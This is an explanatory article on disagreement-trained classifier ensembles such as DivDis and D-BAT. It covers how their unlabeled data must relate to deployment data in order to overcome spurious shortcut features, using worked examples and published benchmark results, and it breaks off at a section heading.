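# Disagreement-trained ensembles when the unlabeled data differs from deployment

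## How do disagreement-trained ensembles use unlabeled data?

A disagreement-trained ensemble is a group of classifiers trained on the same labeled examples, with an extra term in the training objective that encourages them to give different answers on a separate set of unlabeled inputs. Researchers developed the technique for training sets that contain a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in that data but not elsewhere. An ordinary classifier often learns the shortcut. If several classifiers fit the same labels in different ways, one of them may have learned the property that the label is meant to track, and a person can identify it with a few extra labels.

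This line of work began with two methods. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training).

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with cows and camels. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that looks at the animal gets every training image right, and so does one that looks only at the background. The two would disagree on a photograph of a cow in the desert, but the training set has none. The animal is the intended feature and the background is the spurious feature. Because the background predicts every training label, the training set has a complete correlation, and the labels give no reason to prefer either classifier. This is a case of underspecification, in which several different functions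 explain the data equally well.

Real data can have the same flaw. Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to find the drain, and it will then do worse on untreated patients.

Holding back some training images for testing does not help, because they contain the same shortcut. Lee and colleagues formalize this with a near-optimal set, which contains every function whose average loss on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Functions in this set give almost identical answers on anything drawn from the training distribution. Lee and colleagues therefore compare them on the unlabeled set and treat two functions as the same if they agree on every input in it. This lets them search over lists of predictions instead of an unmanageable space of functions. A difference between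 two classifiers has no effect on the disagreement term unless it appears on at least one unlabeled input.

### Why an ordinary ensemble repeats the shortcut

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts one model until it fits the labels. When several features could each fit the labels, the model tends to rely on the simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied this simplicity bias with artificial features. It counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with that feature alone.

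They also built a set of images of a kind later called dominoes. Each joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10, and in training a zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these images by relying only on the digit. Randomizing the photographs did not change their accuracy, but randomizing the digits reduced it to chance. One of the same network designs, trained on the photographs without the digits, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were not too hard to learn. Pagliardini and colleagues later added a version with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST in place of the vehicles.

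Shah and colleagues hypothesized that real spurious features are usually the simple ones, but their artificial data could not establish this. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic images because the field had no general definition of a feature. They gave a rigorous definition and established simplicity bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

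An ordinary ensemble trains several networks separately from different random starting points and combines their answers. Shah and colleagues tried this on data with one simple but noisy feature and many complicated features without noise. Every network relied on the noisy feature and failed on the same inputs, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75% accuracy. When all the features were equally simple, the networks relied on different ones, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20%. Random starting points therefore add little useful variety when a shortcut feature is simpler than all the others.

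The standard photographic test of this problem is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. An ERM model averaged 97.3% accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group, which is why papers on Waterbirds report worst-group accuracy. Researchers still use the dataset, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labeled as waterbirds are actually landbirds, so accuracy gaps of a point or two deserve little weight.

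Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds harder by deleting the exceptions from the training set, which turns a 95% correlation into a complete one. They used the original validation images, without labels, as the unlabeled set. All the ensembles in their comparison had two members:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, then head selection | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

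Guessing would score 50%. DivDis uses a few extra labels to choose between its members, and the middle row shows a plain ensemble with the same selection step. The plain ensemble gained about one point from this step, presumably because neither member was worth choosing, so the extra labels alone don't explain DivDis's advantage. Unlike DivDis, the plain ensemble was not trained on the unlabeled images.

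Gains on data with a natural shortcut can be much smaller. On the chest X-rays of patients without a drain, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis raised the classifier's chance of ranking a diseased image above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Two ways to score disagreement

Both methods add a term for the unlabeled set to the ordinary loss on the labeled data, but they define disagreement differently.

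D-BAT scores one unlabeled input at a time. Take a task with two classes, 0 and 1. Let p₁(0) and p₁(1) be the probabilities that the first model assigns to the classes on that input, and p₂(0) and p₂(1) those of the second model. The agreement penalty is

−log( p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) )

The sum in the brackets is the probability that the models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own predicted probabilities. The penalty is close to zero when they are almost certain to differ, and it grows without limit as agreement becomes certain. Training minimizes the second model's classification loss on the labeled data plus α times this penalty on the unlabeled set, where the experimenter chooses the weight α. With more than two classes, D-BAT keeps the class that one model predicts and combines all the others into a second class.

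DivDis scores a whole batch. Let P(a,b) be the proportion of the batch on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, computed from their probabilities, and let P₁(a) and P₂(b) be the proportions for each head separately. (A head is a small final layer that turns the features of a shared network into an answer.) The disagreement term is the mutual information between the heads,

Σ P(a,b) · log[ P(a,b) / (P₁(a)·P₂(b)) ], summed over all pairs of answers.

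It is zero when knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's. A second, label-balance term compares the answers of each head with an expected label distribution Q:

Σ Pᵢ(a) · log[ Pᵢ(a) / Q(a) ], summed over the answers, for each head i.

Q is usually the label distribution of the training set. The full objective is the sum of the heads' classification losses, the mutual information weighted by λ₁, and the label-balance term weighted by λ₂.

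In this example, the unlabeled batch has four images: a cow on grass, a camel on sand, a cow on sand and a camel on grass. The first classifier has learned to classify by background, so it gives "camel" a probability of 0.9 on sand and 0.1 on grass. The table gives the scores of four equally confident candidates for the second classifier. These illustrative scores were calculated from the published formulas with natural logarithms and do not appear in either paper.

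| Second classifier | "Camel" on the four images | D-BAT penalty (average) | Mutual information | Label balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the background classifier | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Looks at the animal | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the background classifier | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Always favors "cow" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.37 |

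Mutual information is zero for the animal classifier, as intended, but it is also zero for the head that always favors "cow", because a constant answer carries no information. The label-balance term is meant to exclude that head.

The D-BAT penalty is lowest for the classifier that reverses the background rule. Only the loss on labeled data counts against this classifier, because it would call a training cow on grass a camel. In the same illustration, adding the average classification loss on one labeled cow on grass and one labeled camel on sand, with α set to 1, gives totals of 1.06 for the animal classifier, 1.82 for the copy and 2.50 for the reversal. The reversal has the lowest total once α exceeds roughly 2.9. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α between one millionth and 1 in their experiments.

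Lee and colleagues chose statistical independence as their target because a function and its exact opposite disagree on everything while relying on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues use the same example to argue that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use", because two exact opposites have the maximum mutual information and DivDis would therefore count them as having no diversity.

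Pagliardini and colleagues, however, used a different kind of unlabeled set in their demonstration. In the toy problem of Lee and colleagues, the two features agree on some unlabeled points and conflict on others, but Pagliardini and colleagues sampled only points where they conflict. On those points, the classifier that uses the intended feature is the exact opposite of the one that uses the shortcut. Dropping the first two images from the batch above has the same effect, and the mutual information of the animal classifier rises from 0 to 0.22, the same as the copy's. Each objection is sound for its own unlabeled set. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later found that the two losses do best at different values of what they call the "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the spurious feature gives the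 correct label. One minus that ratio is the mix rate, the share of inputs on which the two features conflict.

### Training order and head selection

D-BAT trains its models one after another. The first is a plain ERM model, which normally picks up the simplest feature. The second fits the labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabeled set, and each later model must disagree with all the earlier ones. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the models together but found it unstable. On a toy problem, joint training produced two models that were diverse but more complicated than necessary, and neither was the simple ERM solution. They wanted to keep that solution because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is the spurious one.

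DivDis trains all its heads at once on one shared network. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one. In Lee and colleagues' toy problem, both heads first learned nearly the same function and diverged only after about 100 steps, once they fitted the labels. DivDis and D-BAT differ in both training order and loss, so a direct comparison cannot show which difference matters. Benoit and colleagues therefore built a sequential version of DivDis to isolate the effect of the loss.

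Training leaves several classifiers that fit the labels equally well, and someone has to choose. Lee and colleagues call this second stage disambiguation, and they describe three ways to do it:

- **Active querying:** a person labels the few unlabeled inputs on which the heads differ most, and the most accurate head wins. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, and on the dominoes a single label was enough.
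- **Random querying:** a person labels a random sample, which can happen before training but wastes labels on inputs where the heads agree. On the dominoes this took about 32 labels.
- **Inspection:** a person looks at heat maps of the image regions that each head relies on. This needs no new labels, but the person must know which region ought to matter.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with random querying, 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ² labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second-best. For two heads, a gap of 0.5 and 95% confidence, their formula gives 36 labels, though the paper doesn't report this number. The proof assumes that the labeled inputs are a random sample from the target distribution.

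Pagliardini and colleagues either average the models' probabilities or keep the model with the best validation accuracy. For the dominoes, they drew the validation images from a distribution where the digit is random, as it is in the test. Selection can only choose among the models that training produced, so Benoit and colleagues consider the first stage, training, the critical one. Their experiments assume a perfect selector.

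### Training data, unlabeled set and deployment

Disagreement-trained ensembles involve three distributions. The training data supply the labels, the unlabeled set supplies the inputs on which the classifiers must disagree, and the deployment distribution is the source of the inputs the finished system receives in use. Experiments use a test distribution to stand in for deployment. A test is matched if the unlabeled set comes from the test distribution and mismatched if it comes from another.

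DivDis assumes the matched case. Lee and colleagues define the problem as learning from a labeled source dataset and unlabeled inputs from the target distribution, where they want the classifier to perform well. The 82.4% on Waterbirds is a matched result because the unlabeled validation images have the same balance of birds and backgrounds as the test images.

Pagliardini and colleagues are less consistent about what D_ood means. In their introduction, they define it as the distribution on which they will test the models and add that it "is not known during training". In their derivation, however, they assume access to unlabeled samples from it, and in an appendix they write that the unlabeled data may differ from the eventual target data. Their experiments cover both situations, so in some of them D_ood is not the test distribution. The mismatched experiments include dominoes whose unlabeled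 versions contain no cars or trucks. The difference matters in practice because the unlabeled set has to exist before training ends, and a matched set requires inputs from deployment to be available by then.

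## What must the unlabeled set contain for disagreement to find the intended feature?

At a minimum, the unlabeled set must contain inputs on which the intended and spurious features predict different labels. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that when only two features exist, a set of such inputs is enough for D-BAT to move its second model from one feature to the other. With a third feature, such a set can be insufficient, and the training loss may not reveal the problem.

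### A theorem for two features

In Theorem 3.1, each input has an intended feature C and a spurious feature S, which each take the value 0 or 1. (Pagliardini and colleagues swap the letters, but the proof treats the two features symmetrically.) In training, C, S and the label always have the same value, and both values are equally common. The first model predicts the value of S with certainty. The unlabeled set contains the combinations missing from training, where C and S differ. According to the theorem, a second model trained on D-BAT's objective will then predict the value of C and ignore S.

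Let q(c, s) be the probability that the second model assigns to label 1 when C = c and S = s. The proof only has to determine the four values of q.

1. To fit the training labels, the second model needs q(0, 0) = 0 and q(1, 1) = 1.
2. When C is 0 and S is 1, the first model predicts 1. The two models differ only if the second predicts 0, so the agreement penalty is −log(1 − q(0, 1)).
3. When C is 1 and S is 0, the first model predicts 0, and the penalty is −log q(1, 0).
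4. The average penalty is therefore −½ log(1 − q(0, 1)) − ½ log q(1, 0). Neither part can fall below zero, and both reach zero only when q(0, 1) = 0 and q(1, 0) = 1.

In all four cases q equals c, as the theorem states.

The labels determine q(0, 0) and q(1, 1), and the disagreement term determines q(0, 1) and q(1, 0). If the unlabeled set had no inputs where the features conflict, q(0, 1) and q(1, 0) would drop out of the objective, and the second model could take any values on such inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues note that the proof "crucially relies" on unlabeled inputs that carry one feature without the other. They call these new combinations counterfactual correlations. In the cows and camels example, these are cows on sand and camels on grass.

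The theorem is worded more loosely than its proof. It makes the unlabeled distribution uniform over every combination of C, S and label that training lacks. Read literally, this includes inputs whose features are both 0 but whose label is 1. A third of the unlabeled inputs would then have matching features and, without their labels, be identical to training inputs. The second model cannot fit the training label on such an input and also disagree with the first model there.

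If the second model can set each of its four probabilities freely, a short calculation that is not in the paper shows that the best compromise gives the wrong label a probability of α/(3 + α) on training inputs, where α is the weight on the agreement penalty. This probability is one quarter when α is 1. It exceeds one half when α is greater than 3, so the model then gets its training examples wrong. This does not happen in the proof, which averages over only the two conflicting combinations.

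### A third feature that breaks only in deployment

The theorem also assumes that only C and S predict the label. The following example, which is not from any of the papers, adds another spurious feature, T. In training, C, S and T all equal the label. In the unlabeled set, S always conflicts with C, but T still always equals C. T and C differ only in deployment.

In the cow and camel example, T could be a photographer's watermark that appears on every camel picture and no cow picture in both the training data and the unlabeled set, whatever the background. In deployment, the watermark is unrelated to the animal.

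Three binary features have eight possible combinations. The first model uses S, as before.

| C (correct answer) | S (first model's answer) | T | Where the case occurs | Second model using C | Second model using T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Training and deployment | Right | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Training and deployment | Right | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Unlabeled set and deployment | Right, disagrees with first | Right, disagrees with first |
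| 1 | 0 | 1 | Unlabeled set and deployment | Right, disagrees with first | Right, disagrees with first |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Deployment only | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Deployment only | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Deployment only | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Deployment only | Right | Wrong |

Training uses only the top four rows, where a model that uses T gives the same answers as one that uses C. Both fit every label and disagree with the first model on every unlabeled input, so both reach a loss of zero. If all eight cases are equally common in deployment, the model using C scores 100% and the model using T scores 50%, the same as guessing.

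Head selection cannot fix this if training produced the model that uses T, because the first model also scores 50% in deployment and neither member is worth choosing. Extra labels from the unlabeled set would overstate how well the model that uses T performs in deployment, since it is right on every input in that set.

A different disagreement loss would not help either. DivDis works when only half the unlabeled inputs conflict, but adding the two training rows to the unlabeled set still leaves C and T inseparable, because any loss that depends only on the models' answers to the training and unlabeled inputs has the same value for both. Lee and colleagues build this into their definition of equivalent functions, and they describe the unlabeled set as specifying the "directions of functional variation" that matter most.

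A later method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), trains its heads to disagree confidently, but only on the inputs where they already disagree most. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) assume that every pair of candidate features disagrees on at least some of the target data. The example violates this assumption.

Something other than the loss has to break the tie between C and T. The tie includes 16 rules with zero loss, because a rule that is right in the top four rows can give either answer in each of the other four. Their deployment accuracy averages 75%, and the rule that uses T is the least accurate.

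Networks favor some of these rules over others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", meaning how easily a model can extract and use it. Networks sometimes rely more on the less predictive of two features when it is more available. In the paper's experiments, this bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones and grew with depth. A network could therefore easily learn a bold watermark instead of an animal's shape, in which case D-BAT would have replaced one shortcut with another.

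Methods that edit training images to break a suspected shortcut, for instance by replacing a photograph's background, face a similar problem. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any collection of edits covers only some of them. It cites earlier work on a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another. It also cites a result that no general solution exists without side information, because two causal models can produce the same training distribution and still differ on which feature is stable. For D-BAT and DivDis, the unlabeled set is the side information, and in the example it contains nothing that separates T from C.

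### Missing conflicts and different rates

A feature that breaks only in deployment is one of five ways in which an unlabeled set can miss. The others are:

- The set contains no inputs on which the intended and spurious features conflict.
- It contains the right conflict, but at another rate.
- It contains the right conflict amid other content, such as different objects.
- Its inputs are so easy to tell from the training data that the models can disagree just by recognizing where an input came from.

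An unlabeled set can have several of these faults at once. Benoit and colleagues describe unlabeled data only by its spurious ratio and leave its other properties to future work.

Suppose the unlabeled photographs also show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The animal classifier and the background classifier agree on all of them, so disagreement cannot separate the two. Benoit and colleagues explain that both methods should fall to chance accuracy as the unlabeled set approaches this perfect correlation. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by using unlabeled data in which the spurious feature does not always match the label.

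Here the training loss does indicate a problem. In the idealized setting of the theorem, with α set to 1, the second model's lowest possible total loss is 1.39 instead of zero, and it reaches that only by giving each label a probability of 50% on every input, including the training examples. For DivDis, two heads that confidently fit the labels have a mutual information of about 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Both figures follow from the published formulas, but neither paper reports them. If the disagreement term stays high while the models fit the labels, the set may have too few conflicts, or the network may be unable to learn the other feature. A low value is weaker evidence, because recognizing the source can also produce it.

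A difference in how often each combination appears does no harm by itself. Suppose cows on sand and camels on grass make up 20% of the unlabeled set and 60% of deployment. A model that has learned to classify by animal is right on every combination, so its accuracy does not depend on how common each one is.

The conflict rate can still do harm during training. D-BAT penalizes agreement even on an ordinary cow on grass, where both classifiers should agree. DivDis aims for independent predictions, which conflict on half the inputs when the classes are balanced. Benoit and colleagues proved that, in a simple task with straight decision boundaries, each method recovers the intended classifier only at the conflict rate that its training objective favors.

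When the unlabeled set has the wrong rate of conflicts, training can reach a lower loss by learning the wrong rule, so a falling loss does not show that the model is learning the intended one. Someone who knew the rate could calculate the loss that the intended classifier should have and compare it with the observed loss. In the earlier illustration with four photographs, half of them conflicts, the animal classifier had an average D-BAT penalty of 0.96. An equally confident model with a penalty of 0.20 would also be disagreeing on inputs where the features match. This check is not from the papers, and a user may not know the rate.

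Data with several spurious features also have no single rate. Benoit and colleagues built image data with two spurious labelings, each easier for a different network design to learn. One unlabeled set reversed the first labeling on every image and left the second correct on half of them. D-BAT did well with the design that learned the reversed labeling more easily, but fell almost to chance with the other. Whether an unlabeled set works can therefore depend on which spurious feature the first model learns.

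### Conflicts amid other content

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried unlabeled images of things the classifier would never have to classify. In one experiment, the training and test images showed handwritten digits from 0 to 4, colored so that color predicted the digit in training. The unlabeled images showed digits from 5 to 9 in random colors. In a dominoes experiment, the unlabeled images joined a zero or a one to a photograph of a frog, a cat or some other subject that was not a car or truck.

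The spurious feature varies freely in these images, but the intended feature has no correct value because a frog is neither a car nor a truck. A low agreement penalty shows that the second model no longer relies on the handwritten digit, but it doesn't show what the model relies on instead.

The second model could learn to tell cars from trucks. It would then sort frogs and cats into the two classes somewhat arbitrarily and, if the digits are random, disagree with the digit classifier about half the time. Alternatively, it could use the digit when the photograph shows a vehicle and reverse its answer when the photograph shows anything else. It would then disagree on every such non-vehicle photograph and receive a lower penalty, even though it could not tell a car from a truck.

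The loss therefore favors the less useful model. Whether training finds that model depends on what the network learns most easily. D-BAT still improved on ordinary training in most of these experiments, though by widely varying amounts. This suggests that the network often learns something useful first. The theorem does not predict this, since it covers only inputs on which both features have a definite value. Lee and colleagues exclude unfamiliar content by assuming that the training and target data are different mixtures of the same underlying groups.

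### Disagreement by recognizing the unlabeled set

The vehicle detector above illustrates a limitation that Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when it is easier to distinguish the unlabeled set from the training data than to learn those features. A badly chosen unlabeled set then introduces an additional shortcut.

If all the unlabeled photographs of cows and camels came from a different camera that gave them a slight blue tint, the second model could classify untinted photographs by background and reverse that answer for tinted ones. It would fit every training label and disagree with the first model on every unlabeled photograph, without using the animal.

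This rule's accuracy depends on the mix rate in deployment, r. On tinted photographs, the rule is right only where the background is misleading, so it scores r, while on untinted ones it scores 1 − r. If the mix rate is one half, it scores 50% on both. But if the test images are all tinted and all conflicts, it scores 100%, and we can't distinguish it from a real animal classifier by its test accuracy.

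D-BAT's loss can favor this rule. When half the unlabeled photographs are conflicts, the animal classifier has the penalty of 0.96 given above. An equally confident model that recognizes the tint fits the labels just as well and has a penalty of 0.20, so its total loss is lower for every positive α.

DivDis would penalize this rule, because exact opposites have high mutual information, but it would not penalize every rule that relies on the tint. A head could recognize the tint and then classify the tinted photographs by something irrelevant, such as brightness. If brightness were unrelated to the background and split the photographs in the expected proportions, both of DivDis's extra terms would be zero.

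Daniels and colleagues list the same weakness among the limitations of ACE, whose heads may fit the labeled data but disagree by using unrelated features. They think this is more likely when the unlabeled inputs are also harder than the training inputs. In their test on detecting falsified measurements, all the unlabeled inputs were harder, including those on which the intended and spurious features agreed.

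Other researchers use nearly the same training procedure to detect that two datasets differ. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes classifiers trained to agree with an existing model on one dataset and disagree with it on another. If their disagreement rate on held-out inputs is unusually high for the second dataset compared with the first, that is evidence of covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs. In that setting, successful disagreement indicates that a classifier can tell the datasets apart, whether or not it has found a meaningful new feature.

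Holding back some unlabeled photographs would catch a model that had memorized individual images, but not one that recognizes the blue tint, because the held-out photographs have it too. When Daniels and colleagues used held-out loss to choose among D-BAT models on Waterbirds, the results were extremely poor. They write that this was probably because D-BAT can "overfit" the disagreement loss. So they chose models by accuracy on held-out labeled training data instead. This guards against a model that gives up accuracy on the labeled data in order to disagree, but a model that recognizes the tint can still score well.

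Pagliardini and colleagues report that larger networks also needed a smaller α, because a high-capacity model can more easily find ways to disagree without using different features. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, they trained a large network and settled on an α of one millionth. They also favor a small α when the unlabeled set resembles the training data, because strong pressure to disagree can force the second model into errors on inputs the first already handles well.

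A smaller α reduces how much the model gains by recognizing the source, but it does not make the animal classifier's loss lower than the tint-recognizing model's. The outcome then depends more on the network's inductive biases. For their natural image datasets, Pagliardini and colleagues chose α by accuracy on labeled validation images, so they used labels to get information that the disagreement loss could not provide.

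One attempt to do without a separate unlabeled set altered training inputs until the models disagreed. This worked for points on a plane but not for deep networks on complex inputs. These networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that some small alteration will usually make them disagree, whether or not they use different features.

Daniels and colleagues suggest that future work could penalize differences between the network's internal representations of the training and unlabeled data. That would make the source harder to recognize, but it would not help with the watermark, which looks the same in both sets.

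## What happened when ensembles were diversified on one shift and tested on another?

D-BAT kept part of its advantage over ordinary training when its unlabeled data came from a different distribution than the test data. Pagliardini and colleagues measured this on five datasets in 2022. On the three that allow a direct comparison, D-BAT kept about 86%, 66% and 34% of the accuracy it had gained with matched unlabeled data. In the artificial datasets, however, the shortcut that failed in the test data also failed in the mismatched unlabeled data, and only the content around it changed.

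### What changed in the mismatched tests

Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models in each experiment, and their main results give the accuracy of whichever did better on labeled validation images. For the mismatched runs, they kept the test images and replaced the unlabeled ones. The colored-digit experiment was an exception because it also removed half of the classes.

| Task | Test images and matched unlabeled set | Mismatched unlabeled set | What fails in both |
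|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with clothing | Coats and dresses, each joined to a random 0 or 1 | Other kinds of clothing, each joined to a 0 or 1 | The digit |
| Digits with photographs | Cars and trucks, each joined to a random 0 or 1 | Frogs, cats and other subjects, each joined to a 0 or 1 | The digit |
| Colored digits | Digits 0 to 9 in random colors | Digits 5 to 9 in random colors (the test has only 0 to 4) | The color |
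| Camelyon17 | Tissue from hospital 5 | Tissue from hospital 4 | Probably the look of the stain |
| Office-Home | Ordinary photographs of objects | Artistic images of objects | No known single feature |

The first three tasks have a complete correlation in training. The last two use natural data, where nobody planted a shortcut.

Camelyon17 consists of microscope slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals, some showing breast cancer that has spread. These experiments use the version in WILDS, a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in realistic ways. A classifier predicts whether the center of a small square patch of a slide contains any tumor. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the data is divided. Hospitals 1 to 3 supply the labeled training patches, hospital 4 the validation patches and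 hospital 5 the test patches. Hospitals 4 and 5 also supply about 600,000 unlabeled patches each, from slides that do not appear in the labeled data.

Even the matched unlabeled set for Camelyon17 differs from the test set in its share of tumor patches. Half of the labeled test patches show tumor, but Sagawa and colleagues expect about 95% of the unlabeled patches to be normal tissue.

Office-Home has 65 categories of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on clip art and product pictures together and tested on photographs. The matched unlabeled set contained photographs, and the mismatched one contained art.

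They also tested Waterbirds, with its original 95% correlation, but only in the matched setting. D-BAT raised accuracy there from 86.0% to 88.7%.

### How much of the gain survived

The surviving share of the gain is (mismatched accuracy − ERM accuracy) / (matched accuracy − ERM accuracy). For the digits with clothing, D-BAT gained 41.9 points over ERM with the matched set and 36.1 with the mismatched set, so 86% of the gain survived. The shares in this table are not in the paper but are calculated from its published accuracies.

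| Task | ERM | D-BAT, matched | D-BAT, mismatched | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% | 86% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% | 66% |
| Digits with photographs | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 34% |
| Colored digits | 12.3% matched, 27.1% mismatched | 90.2% | 90.1% | Not comparable |
| Office-Home | 50.4% matched, 51.7% mismatched | 51.1% | 51.7% | No clear gain |

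On the colored digits, D-BAT scored 90.2% in the matched task and 90.1% in the mismatched one. The matched task has ten classes and the mismatched task has five, so guessing scores 10% in the first and 20% in the second. The mismatched task is therefore easier, and the same accuracy means a little less in it. D-BAT closed 89% of the gap between ERM and a perfect score in the matched task and 86% in the mismatched one, by a calculation that is also not in the paper. Little was lost under the mismatch, though the change of task prevents a clean measurement.

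On Office-Home, D-BAT's matched gain was only 0.7 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 for D-BAT and 1.0 for ERM. ERM's accuracy also differs between the two settings even though ERM does not use the unlabeled set, so something else must have changed as well. The surviving share means little when the gain is this small. The formula gives 0% for the single models and 86% for the averaged pairs.

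Disagreement may be a weak training signal with 65 classes. D-BAT rewards the second model for avoiding the first model's answer, which still leaves 64 others. The first model was also right about half the time, and on those images the second model could disagree only by being wrong.

The 66% figure for Camelyon17 depends on choosing the better of the two models. Averaging their predictions avoids that choice. The averaged D-BAT pair scored 91.9% in the matched test and 85.9% in the mismatched one, against 80.9% for an averaged ERM pair, so 45% of the gain over ERM remained in the mismatched test.

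### Why clothing transferred better than photographs

The two dominoes tasks use the same digits and the same kind of mismatch, yet one kept 86% of its gain and the other 34%. Pagliardini and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it has several plausible causes.

One difference between the datasets is how closely the new content resembles the old. The other clothing in Fashion-MNIST includes shirts, pullovers and trousers. Sleeves and outlines help to distinguish a coat from a dress, and they also vary among these items, so a second model that learned to look at sleeves could disagree with the first. It is harder to see which features a frog shares with a car or a truck.

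The photographs may also be easier to distinguish from cars and trucks, since six of the eight remaining CIFAR-10 categories are animals. That would favor the rule from the previous section that uses the digit on cars and trucks and reverses its answer on everything else. Every test image shows a car or a truck, so this rule would score 50%, only eight points below D-BAT's 58.0%.

The intended feature was also harder to learn. D-BAT reached only 73.3% on the photographs even with a matched set, and Lee and colleagues reported a little over 75% for DivDis on similar images. If the network barely learns to tell cars from trucks under good conditions, a less informative unlabeled set could easily make it rely on the digit again.

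A further result complicates the first explanation. Pagliardini and colleagues also built dominoes that joined a 0 or a 1 to a 7 or a 9, so both halves were handwritten digits. They report an improvement of 28% with unlabeled images whose second half came from other classes, compared with 38% for the clothing. These are apparently percentage points, since the main results give 36 points for the clothing. The replacement content was again of the same kind as the original, but the gain was smaller. They don't report accuracy with matched unlabeled data for this set, so the share of the gain that survived is unknown.

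The overall accuracies also hide how the models do on the images that matter. In the test the digit is random, so on about half of the images it points to the right answer. Even a model that gets all of those right must have a certain minimum accuracy on the other half to reach its overall score. If the overall accuracy is A%, that minimum is 2A − 100:

| Task | ERM | Mismatched D-BAT | Matched D-BAT |
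|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with clothing | 6% | 78% | 90% |
| Digits with photographs | 0% | 16% | 47% |

These minimums are not from the paper. The true figures are close to them if the models still do well on images like those in training, where the digit and the picture agree. The mismatched model for the photographs would then have followed the digit on more than four-fifths of the images where it was misleading. Or it may have ignored the digit and told cars from trucks only slightly better than chance, which would give 58% accuracy on both halves. Its accuracy on held-out training images would show which happened.

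Pagliardini and colleagues ran the experiment with five random seeds. The results averaged 58.0% with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so training reached about the same partial solution each time rather than succeeding in a few runs and failing in most.

### The relevant shift was foreseen

Pagliardini and colleagues present the mismatched runs as a test of whether D-BAT "generalizes to new domains". In the artificial tasks, that phrase has a narrow meaning. The unlabeled images contain new clothing, new photographs or new digit shapes, but whoever assembled them knew which shortcut to break, so the digit or the color no longer predicts the picture.

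The results therefore show that D-BAT can often tolerate irrelevant or unfamiliar content in the unlabeled data when the right features conflict there. None of the five tasks tests what happens when the unlabeled set breaks one shortcut and deployment breaks another, as with the watermark in the previous section. A dominoes test of this case could join three pictures that all predict the label in training, vary the first independently of the label in the unlabeled set, and vary both the first and the second that way in the test. The results also provide little evidence about how often the features should conflict, which Benoit and colleagues found to matter a great deal and which the next section discusses.

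Camelyon17 comes closer to testing an unforeseen shift, since nobody chose hospital 4 to break the particular cues that fail at hospital 5. Still, the two hospitals probably differ from the training hospitals in similar ways. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on new data, attributes the shift in Camelyon17 largely to differences in staining and imaging. Someone who used hospital 4 to prepare for hospital 5 would be assuming that the new hospital's slides also differ in these respects, which is fairly safe because slides from any new hospital are likely to.

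The WILDS results support this reading. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM models with and without random alterations to the training images, including color changes that imitate differences in staining. The alterations raised accuracy at hospital 5 from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabeled images. Much of the problem is therefore variation that people can describe in advance. The alterations also included other changes, such as masking part of an image, so the experiment does not show that color is the only cue that fails.

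### Which labels chose the models

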